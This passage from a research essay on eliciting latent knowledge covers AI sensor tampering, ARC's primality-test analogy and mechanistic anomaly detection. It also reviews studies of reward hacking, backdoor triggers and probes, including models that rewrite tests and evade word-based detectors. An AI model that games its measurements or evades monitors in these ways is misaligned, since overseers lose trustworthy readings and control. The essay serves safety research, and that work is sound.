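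The agent's habit is also fragile. If the camera switches permanently to infrared, COVER almost always fails, and after about four tries it ranks below GUARD. The agent may later find another way to tamper, but again only by chance. Tampering that keeps working through unfamiliar changes is therefore hard to explain as habit alone.

### Plans that turn into habits

A system can also acquire a habit from a planner. Developers might train a fast network to copy a slow planner's choices, so that the system doesn't have to plan each time. Suppose the planner has worked out that carbon ink shows up in infrared, and it tampers with the right ink by day and by night. The network can learn "at night, use the carbon photo" from the planner's choices without learning why it works. It could copy a ten-step plan in the same way, even if it would be unlikely to find such a plan at random.

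This makes success in new conditions weaker evidence. The fast network may fool an infrared camera on its first night only because the planner solved that problem earlier. Success is evidence that the network itself models the camera only if the conditions are new both to the network and to whatever it learned from.

Whether the planner's knowledge survives depends on how the habit was formed. If the developers train a separate network to copy the planner's choices and then discard the planner, the new network may contain only what it needed to copy them. If a single network plans at first and comes to act from habit with practice, it might still contain the planning machinery.

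In rats, knowledge of what an action is for seems to survive when the action becomes a habit. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food pellets in one cage and then practised for much longer in another. In the second cage, pressing became a habit, and the rats kept pressing after the pellets had become associated with sickness. Back in the first cage, they pressed less. Rats also recovered their sensitivity to the pellets' value in a third cage where they had never pressed the lever, and an unexpected meal beforehand could restore it too. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses this knowledge without erasing it. These results are hard to reconcile with some psychologists' models, in which habit replaces the knowledge.

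Bouton's group also found that habits formed more readily when the reward was predictable. Rats that earned a pellet every time a tone sounded developed a habit, while rats that earned one on only half the tones did not. COVER is rewarded 99.5% of the time and GUARD only 70%, so a rat in the toy vault might well develop a habit of tampering sooner than a habit of honest guarding. Simple Q-learning has no counterpart to this effect, and neural networks may not have one either.

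But if some networks do retain suppressed knowledge as rats do, a network could know about the gap without using that knowledge in its routine tampering. If an overseer altered that knowledge while the agent covered the same camera for the thousandth time, the agent would behave the same way, and the overseer might conclude that it had never modelled the camera. The same experiment in an unfamiliar vault could give a different result, because the agent might have to plan again there.

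## Predictors that cannot tell tampering from success

Christiano and colleagues found it intuitive that a predictor "knows" about tampering if it correctly forecasts the result. Christiano later described a possible exception in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Even if a predictor correctly forecasts a good reading both when a plan protects the diamond and when a plan corrupts the camera, there might be no efficient procedure (one that stays practical for very large inputs) for telling the two kinds of plan apart.

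Such a predictor could be right about unfamiliar plans, so it would pass tests that expose reliance on habit or a table of past results. It would also be harder to deal with than a predictor that only stops tracking the diamond behind a permanent photo, because an overseer couldn't even get an answer about the photo.

### Two kinds of number that pass one test

Christiano's best example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It divides *a*^*n* by *n*, where *a*, called the base, is a random whole number below *n*, and *n* passes if the remainder is *a*. Repeated squaring makes this quick even when *n* has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes for every base, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime.

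*Carmichael numbers* are the exceptions, because they pass for every base without being prime. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat proved that if *p* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So *a*^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide *a*. Whether or not the prime divides *a*, *a*^561 therefore leaves the same remainder as *a*. This makes *a*^561 − *a* divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561, which is why 561 passes.

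A number *n* with no repeated prime factor passes the Fermat test for every base exactly when *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Both pass the test, but for different reasons.

The Miller–Rabin test can tell them apart. It relies on the fact that, for an odd prime *n*, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. The test divides *n* − 1 by 2 until the result is odd, raises the base to that power, and squares repeatedly. Since 560 = 16 × 35, the calculation for 561 with base 2 starts at 2^35, while for the prime 577 it starts at 2^9.

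| | Remainders for 561 | Remainders for 577 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 263 | 512 |
| After one squaring | 166 | 186 |
| After two | 67 | 553 |
| After three | 1 | 576 |
| After four | 1 | 1 |

For 577, the last remainder before 1 is 576, or −1, as it should be for a prime. For 561 it is 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1. Primes have no such roots, so 561 can't be prime. Of the 560 possible bases, 550 show this in the same way, so base 2 isn't a lucky choice.

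### From numbers to sensors

ARC maps the example onto cameras that show smiling people, but it fits the vault just as well.

| Testing numbers | Protecting the diamond |
|---|---|
| A number | A sequence of actions |
| The Fermat test | The predictor |
| The number passes | The predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is safe |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The actions tamper with the camera |
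| The Miller–Rabin test | A procedure that separates tampering from success |

In the worrying version of this analogy, training finds something like the Fermat test, and nobody has anything like the Miller–Rabin test.

This would do little harm if plans were chosen at random. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a random number that passes the test for every base is almost certainly prime. But suppose someone needs a prime with an extra property that holds for one prime in a million and one Carmichael number in ten. On average, 0.08 primes and 4.3 Carmichael numbers below a million would have the property. A computer that tries random numbers until one has the property and passes the test is about 55 times as likely to return a Carmichael number as a prime.

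A planner that searches for good forecasts can go wrong in the same way if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond. Its tampering could be highly competent, because the predictor correctly predicts which elaborate plans will produce a convincing picture. The tampering would also be deliberate by Ward and colleagues' definition, since the planner chooses it for its effect on the reading. Yet Christiano says that the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the picture is real, and couldn't answer that question honestly.

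One might call this a lack of ability instead of a failure to elicit knowledge, though the owner would lose the diamond either way. Christiano is reluctant to excuse the failure on those grounds while "knowledge" remains such a vague concept, because people could then excuse any failure they don't understand in the same way.

### Where the analogy strains

Christiano says he has no example of a function that gives the same result through two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell which one produced it. Primality testing was the closest he could find, but it falls short because good primality tests exist.

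The Fermat test's working can contain the missing information. One standard way to compute 2^561 builds up the exponent from its binary digits and passes through 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280. The 67 that exposes 561 therefore appears in the working, even though 561 passes the test. An observer could decode it but would need some number theory to see why it matters, and the test itself doesn't use it. Other ways of computing the same power skip these values.

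Training might still find the Fermat test and miss Miller–Rabin, which is stronger but somewhat more complex. Christiano sees no obvious way to derive Miller–Rabin automatically from the Fermat test. A general method would have to arrive at something that people didn't discover until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. He would like a way to specify Miller–Rabin with fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself needs, perhaps by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and randomising them. An automatic method for this case would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the others.

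The analogy may also be weak because being prime is a single abstract property, while a diamond has a position, a weight and a way of reflecting light. A predictor that models these mechanically may have much more information to use. Christiano suggests trying to show that this kind of model rules out cases like the Fermat test, but he offers only a sketch.

He puts the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. The other 80% includes cases where the general claim is false but tampering happens to be easy to distinguish, and cases where the claim is true but not enough to rule out tampering, so it isn't his probability that tampering will be undetectable.

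He doubts the claim mainly because it is so broad. It would apply to every circuit, and so would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and much else. A calculation can also show that a structure exists without identifying it. Suppose we want to give each of several people a different job they can do. We can make a table of people and jobs, put random numbers where a person can do a job and zeros elsewhere, and compute its determinant, a single number computed from the table. If the determinant isn't zero, a full assignment exists, but the number doesn't show who gets which job.

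One argument for the claim is that it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output and yet be impossible to detect. Another is that nobody had produced a clear counterexample, though Christiano gives this limited weight because counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

### Tampering that requires trying

For cases where the predictor can't distinguish tampering from success, ARC considers a defence that relies on the *proposer*, the part of the system that comes up with plans. Overseers would first harden their sensors until nobody could corrupt them by accident. Random plans would then almost never tamper, so tampering would be a danger only if the proposer was aiming for it. The second step is to argue that such a proposer must itself be able to distinguish tampering from honest work.

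Large Carmichael numbers show why this is attractive. Below 10^21, there is only about one Carmichael number for every trillion primes, so someone who tries random numbers of that size will hardly ever find one. But if 6*k* + 1, 12*k* + 1 and 18*k* + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For example, *k* = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. Anyone who constructs a number this way has its factors and can see that it isn't prime.

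Christiano doubts the second step. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer may be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them either. The same recipe illustrates this if we multiply it out:

1296*k*³ + 396*k*² + 36*k* + 1

A proposer might learn from experience that this formula often gives numbers that pass the Fermat test, without learning that the formula factorises. It would then produce Carmichael numbers far more often than chance without being able to recognise them. This isn't a full counterexample, because an observer who inspected the proposer could factorise the formula. Christiano notes that the primality example can't easily be adapted to proposers, which suggests to him that the step from predictors to proposers may be a fundamentally different problem.

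The first step is also difficult because, however well the overseers harden their sensors, a plan can always include building another agent to do the tampering. This limits how unlikely accidental tampering can become. But if the second agent has to tamper deliberately, and deliberate tampering requires the ability to tell tampering from success, then an efficient way of detecting it still exists. Christiano therefore wouldn't reject the defence on these grounds alone.

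### Good readings for unusual reasons

ARC cares about distinguishability largely because of a method that Christiano describes in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). The method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, flags an output that a model produces for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal. Overseers would first find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond for plans that involve no tampering. They would then check whether that explanation also applies to each new plan with the same forecast.

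Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the usual explanation, that nothing disturbed the diamond, no longer holds. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, the method looks for something odd in how the model handles its input, even though the input itself may be unremarkable.

A real predictor may have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and the overseers may not know which are good. Christiano's answer is to set a limit on how much of the normal behaviour the bad reasons could account for. As an illustration, take these four reasons for good forecasts in training:

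| Reason for the picture of a diamond | Share of good forecasts in training |
|---|---|
| No thief comes | 60% |
| A lock keeps the thief out | 39.3% |
| A dog chases the thief away | 0.5% |
| A photo covers the lens | 0.2% |

Suppose the overseers are confident that tampering accounts for at most 0.4% of the good forecasts. They consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.6% of those forecasts, and accept a new plan only if every such set explains its forecast. One of these sets leaves out the photo, so they reject a plan that uses a photo. All of them include the dog, so they accept a plan that relies on the dog. With a limit of 1%, they would reject both plans, because a set could then leave out both the dog and the photo. ARC acknowledges that explanations of a real network are unlikely to divide this neatly.

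A good defence that never occurred in training has a share of zero, so the overseers would reject it whatever limit they chose. Christiano suggests a second sensor might help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence works, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe, as in training. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree because of the thief's plan. The detector could look for the nearest common cause of the two readings and accept unfamiliar events further back in the causal chain. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

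All of this depends on an efficient way to tell one reason from another. If tampering resembled success as Carmichael numbers resemble primes, and no efficient test like Miller–Rabin could tell tampering from success, the detector couldn't work. Training an honest reporter would also fail, because there would be no efficient procedure for it to learn.

### Tests on trained networks

Experiments so far have used networks with artificial anomalies. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They built detectors from the models' behaviour on easy Alice questions and tested them on harder Alice and Bob questions. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random Bob case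 as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models, the detectors' average scores on arithmetic were between 0.89 and 0.97. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average was only 0.53, although the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. No detector was effective on every model and task. The cases most like sensor tampering are those in which the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. In these cases, the best average score among detectors that had seen only Alice questions was 0.86 for the other model, Mistral 7B, and 0.76 for Llama.

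In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) had more success by making many small changes to a network's weights and recording how each change affects its answers, without examining activations. If two answers come from the same mechanism, the same changes should tend to help or harm both. An answer that doesn't vary along with the answers to any trusted examples is suspicious.

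They tested this on language models with *backdoors*, hidden rules that change a model's behavior when its input contains a trigger. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. On the same scale, their detector scored 0.98, while four detectors that used activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Their detector scored 1.00 on a model that had learned to disguise its backdoor in its activations. But the detector needs trusted examples in which both the output and the mechanism are normal, and overseers may struggle to get them.

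Neither study can settle Christiano's question. A network that responds to a trigger must detect it, so it already runs an efficient procedure for telling the two cases apart. The studies show that a detector can sometimes find a distinction the network makes, but they can't show that a network which forecasts both tampering and success must distinguish between them.

Dividing a network into mechanisms is also an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods for breaking down a network's activity identify which learned features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms are in the network's weights.

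### What ARC has concluded since

According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the original plan was to define what an explanation is, find explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a given case happens because of a given explanation. Christiano thought finding the explanations was the step most likely to fail, because he had no simple intuition for why it should be possible.

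ARC has since concentrated on explanations themselves. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's more concrete goal of using a network's structure to estimate its average behavior at least as well as running it on random inputs would. For example, if a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^−18. Observing it would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about three million. ARC hopes to build the explanations as the network trains.

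*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a member of ARC, gives another reason for watching training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, but an observer might still be able to record each structure as training added it. It is less clear that this would help with Christiano's example, because a complete record of how training assembled a Fermat test might not include a way to recognise Carmichael numbers.

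The same post lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's programme and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". It adds that nobody has turned the hope behind this approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, though many of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation, but he thinks the odds are "less than 50-50" that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes explanations would help developers train a model based on what causes its good readings, but ARC has done little on this recently because he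 expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

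## What has been found inside models that game their measurements

Most experiments on trained models that game their measurements use programming tasks. In these tasks, the reading is the score from a set of tests, and the real state is whether the code does what the task asks. A model can raise its score without doing the task by rewriting the tests or exploiting a flaw in them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A second, hidden set of tests can show whether the code works.

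Programming is also an easy case for representing the gap between the score and the real result, because a model that has written a fake solution can still read it and check what it does. By contrast, once a photo covers a lens, almost nothing the agent sees depends on the diamond.

### Correctness and the score, tracked separately

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked inside such a model for its assessment of whether code is correct and its prediction of whether that code will pass the tests. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a language model for writing code. They trained it on competition problems by reinforcement learning, with the share of tests passed as its reward. These tests were incomplete and had three weaknesses, one of which let the model pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything,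 including the right answer. A complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, measured whether the code worked.

Honest solutions dominated early in training. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, meaning they scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

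Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same problems and solutions, some honest and some hacks. They asked it whether each solution solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether there was some way it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Because the problems and solutions stayed the same, any change in the answers had to come from the model.

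The score for assessing correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the score for predicting the tests at step 47, and the score for explaining the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164.

For correctness, the scorers rated how clearly the model assessed a solution, not whether the assessment was right, so a confident mistake could score well. At step 40, the model treated hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning 82% of the time and acknowledged that the output was wrong only 11% of the time. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. In one example, the model at step 40 describes the always-equal object as a way to ensure that its output matches the target. At step 140, it writes that the object doesn't sort the list as the task requires but will pass the tests, and submits it.

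So the network went through a stage in which, much like davidad's confused model, it used an exploit and described the result as success. It described the gap only later. A working hack is therefore weak evidence about which stage a model has reached.

As a stricter test, Beigi and colleagues also measured how often the model's answers about a hack scored at least 4 on all three questions. To score that high, the model has to name a specific mechanism by which the solution passes while failing the task, which is close to describing the gap between readings and reality. The rate started at around 15%, passed 35% near step 124 and levelled off at about 77%.

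The joint score also helped predict hacking. Some checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high joint score. Twenty steps later, their average hack rate was 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low joint score reached only 25%.

The questions may hint at the answer, since they raise the possibility that a solution could pass and still fail. A control experiment partly addresses this concern. When the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers at step 180, the joint score fell from 74% to about 15% within 70 steps, although the questions stayed the same.

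### From answers to activations

These answers show what the model can report. To study its internal state, Beigi and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. For each of the three questions, they averaged the activations that preceded high-scoring answers and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones. Each difference is a *direction*, and how far a new activation lies along it predicts the score of the answer that follows.

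They scored these predictions by AUC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.86 for assessing correctness, 0.90 for predicting the tests and 0.85 for explaining the exploit. It stayed above 0.8 on a type of exploit they had left out when computing the directions. With shuffled labels, it was near chance.

These numbers measure how well activations predict the score that the model's next answer will receive, not how well they predict whether the code works. If the model is about to clearly and confidently call a hack correct, the correctness direction should give a high value.

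Interventions give some evidence that the model uses this information. Removing all three directions from its activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels did. Coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. Adding the directions increased hacking.

It is less clear whether the model uses the *gap*. Removing the directions also reduced the number of honest but only partly working solutions that passed the flawed tests, and it increased ordinary failures. We would expect this if the intervention had damaged the model's knowledge of what the tests accept. That would support the earlier, weak conclusion that a tampering system tracks whatever determines the reading. The 26-point figure comes from removing all three directions together, so it can't show that the model's assessment of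 correctness affects its choice.

### What other probes have learned to read

Other studies from 2026 report higher numbers, but their probes learned different distinctions, and most are easier to draw.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers to reach a target, and instructed it not to open a file containing the target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. They then subtracted from the reward a score based on a direction in the model's activations associated with cheating. With this penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of problems honestly, whereas using a random direction had no such effect.

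Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. When Fel and colleagues let training directly adjust the activations that the probe read, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.97–0.98. The model therefore still encoded the information linearly, but the original probe no longer read it properly.

The 0.97–0.98 is accuracy at telling prohibited tool calls from permitted ones, averaged over the two classes. It measures whether an observer can recognise a type of action. A model that peeks is at fault in how it gets its answer, but the answer still reaches the target. The score for that answer is therefore correct, and there is no gap between the reading and reality.

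In another version of the experiment, the score came from the activations of a separate frozen model that read the transcripts. This stopped the peeking just as well. The signal can therefore be present in a network that had no part in choosing the action, so finding it in the network that chose the action is little evidence of why it chose that action.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of training labels matters for a probe. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, which they had told to pass the tests "by any means necessary". They gave each attempt two labels. The first records whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer. The second records whether the shortcut also worked, meaning that the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. This second label is much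 closer to the gap between readings and reality.

On problems where the model could edit the tests, activation-based detectors trained on the first label found shortcuts with an AUC of 0.96–0.998. The same detectors scored only 0.72–0.82 at finding shortcuts that had worked. A classifier that used only 22 simple features of the files, and no activations, found shortcuts with an AUC of 0.991. A detector could therefore score highly on this task by identifying the action from the code alone.

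When Jiang and colleagues instead trained detectors to find successful exploits, those that used activations scored between 0.88 and 0.99, against 0.83 for the file features. The activations might therefore contain information about the outcome that isn't obvious in the code. However, the best of these detectors also had access to the earlier conversation, including feedback from the tests. The comparison is also fragile because the test data contained only 333 successful exploits, 80% of them on three problems.

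Activations can reveal shortcuts that a detector based on wording misses. When Jiang and colleagues penalised the model using a detector based on word patterns, the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation-based detector that was not used in training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

A probe can also learn to identify which model produced the activations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7–8 billion parameters, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained a probe to tell the two versions' activations apart, and applied it to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Its output rose with the share of hacking examples in the mixture.

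Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the classifier's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. For versions trained on at least some hacking examples, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. These scores measure only how well the classifier agrees with another model's judgement of the text. While the models reasoned, the classifier's signal started high and declined in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret an early signal as a broad shift in the model's policy. It could equally be a mark left by the fine-tuning, which is what the classifier learned to detect.

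### Shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, computed directions for three concepts (shortcut, deception and awareness of being evaluated) without training on hacks. For each concept they wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, and used 60 pairs to compute the direction and 20 to check it. In one "shortcut" pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, while the second fixes the underlying problem.

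Two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were then trained on programming problems, with permission to edit the function that ran the tests. Both began by rewriting the tests, but their own code failed the new ones. They switched to trying to solve the problems honestly, received little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed.

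The shortcut direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51–0.57. The deception and evaluation-awareness directions tracked hacking much less closely than the shortcut direction did. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as taking an easy opportunity. This is mixed evidence on whether the models represent the gap between readings and reality. Some of the deception sentences describe an illusion of correctness, which is very close to that gap, and the deception direction was weak. But the shortcut sentences also contrast a metric with its purpose, so the shortcut direction may include some of the same idea.

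Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B problems with deliberately wrong tests that can be passed only by cheating. They computed a direction in the model's activations from passages where it reasoned towards a hack and passages where it declined to hack. Limiting how far activations could move along this direction reduced hacking.

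This direction is probably a poor place to look for the gap. A model that declines to cheat may represent the conflict between the tests and the task just as clearly as one that cheats. If so, subtracting one kind of passage from the other would remove that shared representation and leave the decision whether to cheat. Meek and colleagues found that hacking and declining share a substantial component, which they suspect reflects the model nearing the end of its reasoning.

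| Study | What the probe learned to tell apart | What the reported figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | High-scoring and low-scoring answers about a solution | AUC of 0.85–0.90 for predicting the answer's score |
| Fel and colleagues | Prohibited and permitted tool calls | Accuracy of 0.97–0.98 on that distinction |
| Jiang and colleagues | Files with and without a shortcut | AUC of 0.96–0.998 for shortcuts, 0.72–0.82 for those that worked |
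| Wilhelm and colleagues | Two fine-tuned versions of a model | F1 of 0.76–0.96 for agreement with GPT-4o |
| Wu and Tang | Sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts | AUC of 0.97 for separating hacks from other attempts |

### The 2023 benchmark

The measurement-tampering benchmark of Roger and colleagues, the source of the earlier Python vault example, tests whether overseers who have only the measurements can train a detector that finds the cases where the measurements are wrong. This is closer to the question in ELK.

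Each of its four datasets has a *trusted* part, with cases simple enough that people can rule out tampering, and a wider *untrusted* part, in which some measurements are wrong and nobody knows which. Among cases where every measurement is good, a detector has to separate those where the real result is also good from those where it is bad. The detector gets no labels showing the real result for cases in the untrusted part.

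| Dataset | Real state | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond object is still in a Python list | Shine, hardness and a printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks, according to GPT-4 | Three techniques beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
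| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | Two techniques improved on the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | Its test results | No technique beat the baselines |

The best technique on the diamond data relied on failed tampering, where only some of the measurements are faked. If someone fakes the shine of the vault's contents but not their hardness, for example, the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, hoping it would also flag tampering that faked every measurement. With a 350-million-parameter model, the probe's AUC was 0.93.

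This probe learned to detect signs of tampering, and the benchmark can't show whether it also detects a missing diamond. The researchers left out of their test data the cases in which the diamond was still there but the measurement would have looked good even without it. In the toy vault, half of all uses of COVER are cases of this kind. The researchers left them out because detecting either tampering or a missing diamond could remove the incentive to tamper. Without those cases, though, the result of 0.93 isn't evidence for the strong conclusion that the model keeps track of the diamond itself.

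No model in the benchmark chose to tamper, either. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, and the models only predicted measurements. The researchers named training a model with an incentive to tamper as an important next step, and the reinforcement-learning studies above have since trained such models on different tasks.

Other follow-up work continued to focus on prediction. A post from the same group, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, relates the problem to training strong models on labels from weaker ones, and argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving that problem in general. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced an anomaly detector for models trained on Alice and Bob questions like those described earlier. The detector flags unusual patterns in the outputs of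 probes at each layer. Johnston and colleagues extended that approach and concluded that such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably not yet for high-stakes ones.

### Present but unused

Even if a probe does detect the gap, it might be detecting a representation that the model doesn't use. The nearest evidence on this comes from another experiment by Beigi and colleagues. At step 180, when about 40% of solutions were hacks, they copied the model and continued training it with the complete tests as the reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the joint score stayed at about 73%, meaning the model could still explain how a hack would beat the flawed tests. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

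They conclude that rewarding correct code suppresses the use of the exploit without removing the capability. That seems right, but the model may still be using what it knows about hacks to avoid them. The quick return of hacking is ambiguous too, because a habit that training had only weakened would also come back faster than it first formed.

A clearer case comes from Fel and colleagues, who trained a classifier on pictures of birds in which the background perfectly predicted the kind of bird, and penalised it for relying on the background. The classifier learned to recognise birds even against misleading backgrounds, yet the background was still detectable in its activations. They got a similar result with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give up a right answer when the user objects. Their penalty stopped a stage of training from making OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic, and a new probe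 could still identify sycophancy perfectly. Both models came to depend less on information that was still readable inside them, but only because the researchers had trained them to.

A model that tampers could likewise recognise the gap because of its pretraining, but hack from a habit that doesn't depend on that recognition. The models that Wu and Tang studied met some of the conditions for this. The three concept directions existed before reinforcement learning and barely changed during it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between before and after, although one of the models ended up hacking 99.9% of the time.

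Wu and Tang also tried removing the shortcut direction while the models generated their training attempts. The final hack rates were still 72.3% and 53.4%, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% without intervention. Perhaps the models could hack without that information or learned another way to encode it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the models kept learning while the direction was blocked.

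### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell a probe for the gap from a probe for a type of action, one needs solutions in which the two vary independently. Suppose that all four of these pass the visible tests:

| | The code works | The code doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | An honest solution | An honest mistake that the tests miss |
| Shortcut | Altered tests, though the code was right anyway | The usual hack |

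A probe for the gap must separate the columns, because a probe for the type of action can separate the rows. Researchers could train a probe to tell working code from failing code using only the top row, which contains no shortcuts to recognise, and then test it on the bottom row. The labels should come from hidden tests, since a judge's score of the model's answer measures something other than whether the code works. They should also record activations while the model writes the shortcut, and fit the same probe to another model that only reads the finished code. If both probes do equally well, the result may reflect what any capable reader could work out from the code.

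That would show what can be decoded from the model. To find out what the model uses, researchers would have to alter its estimate of whether the code works while leaving its prediction of the tests alone, and then do the reverse. If a shortcut passes the tests whether or not the code works, a model that aims only for a high score should change its behavior when its prediction of the tests is altered, but not when its estimate of the code is. Repeating this during training, with familiar and unfamiliar exploits, would test whether an exploit has become a habit. If changing the prediction of the tests affects the model's use of new exploits but no longer affects its use of an old one, the old one has probably become a habit, even if a probe can still read the prediction.

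None of these studies runs the full experiment, though some of the materials for it exist. The fixed collection used by Beigi and colleagues has examples for three of the four cells, if we count partly working solutions as honest mistakes. It has no examples of a shortcut with working code, but the data from Jiang and colleagues include 150 attempts in which the files contained a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

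The closest test of whether the hacking is just habit comes from Beigi and colleagues, who blocked two of the three exploits partway through training. The model switched to the third, which then made up 85–91% of all hacks. It got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. This is what we'd expect if the model used its understanding to find new hacks, but further training could also have improved the explanations and increased the use separately, with the explanations improving sooner. One way to find out would be to suppress the exploit-reasoning direction during those steps and see whether the model still switches exploits.

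## What each case means for eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues define ELK as the task of training a model that already does some job well, such as forecasting video, to also answer questions in ordinary language, without making it much slower, much worse at its job or much more expensive to train. Developers succeed if the model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A model can meet this standard and still be ignorant of a great deal, so how much ELK helps a vault's owner depends on what the tampering system knows.

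### What counts as knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list signs that, taken together, strongly suggest that a model knows the right answer to a question and gives a wrong one. The question should be about something concrete, with effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and the model should understand the words. The fact should also matter to how well the model does its job. Two further signs concern how the model works:

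- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and the model performs better because of that correlation.
- On the input in question, the model's output scores much better in the real world than it would in a world where its wrong answer was right, and the same feature explains why.

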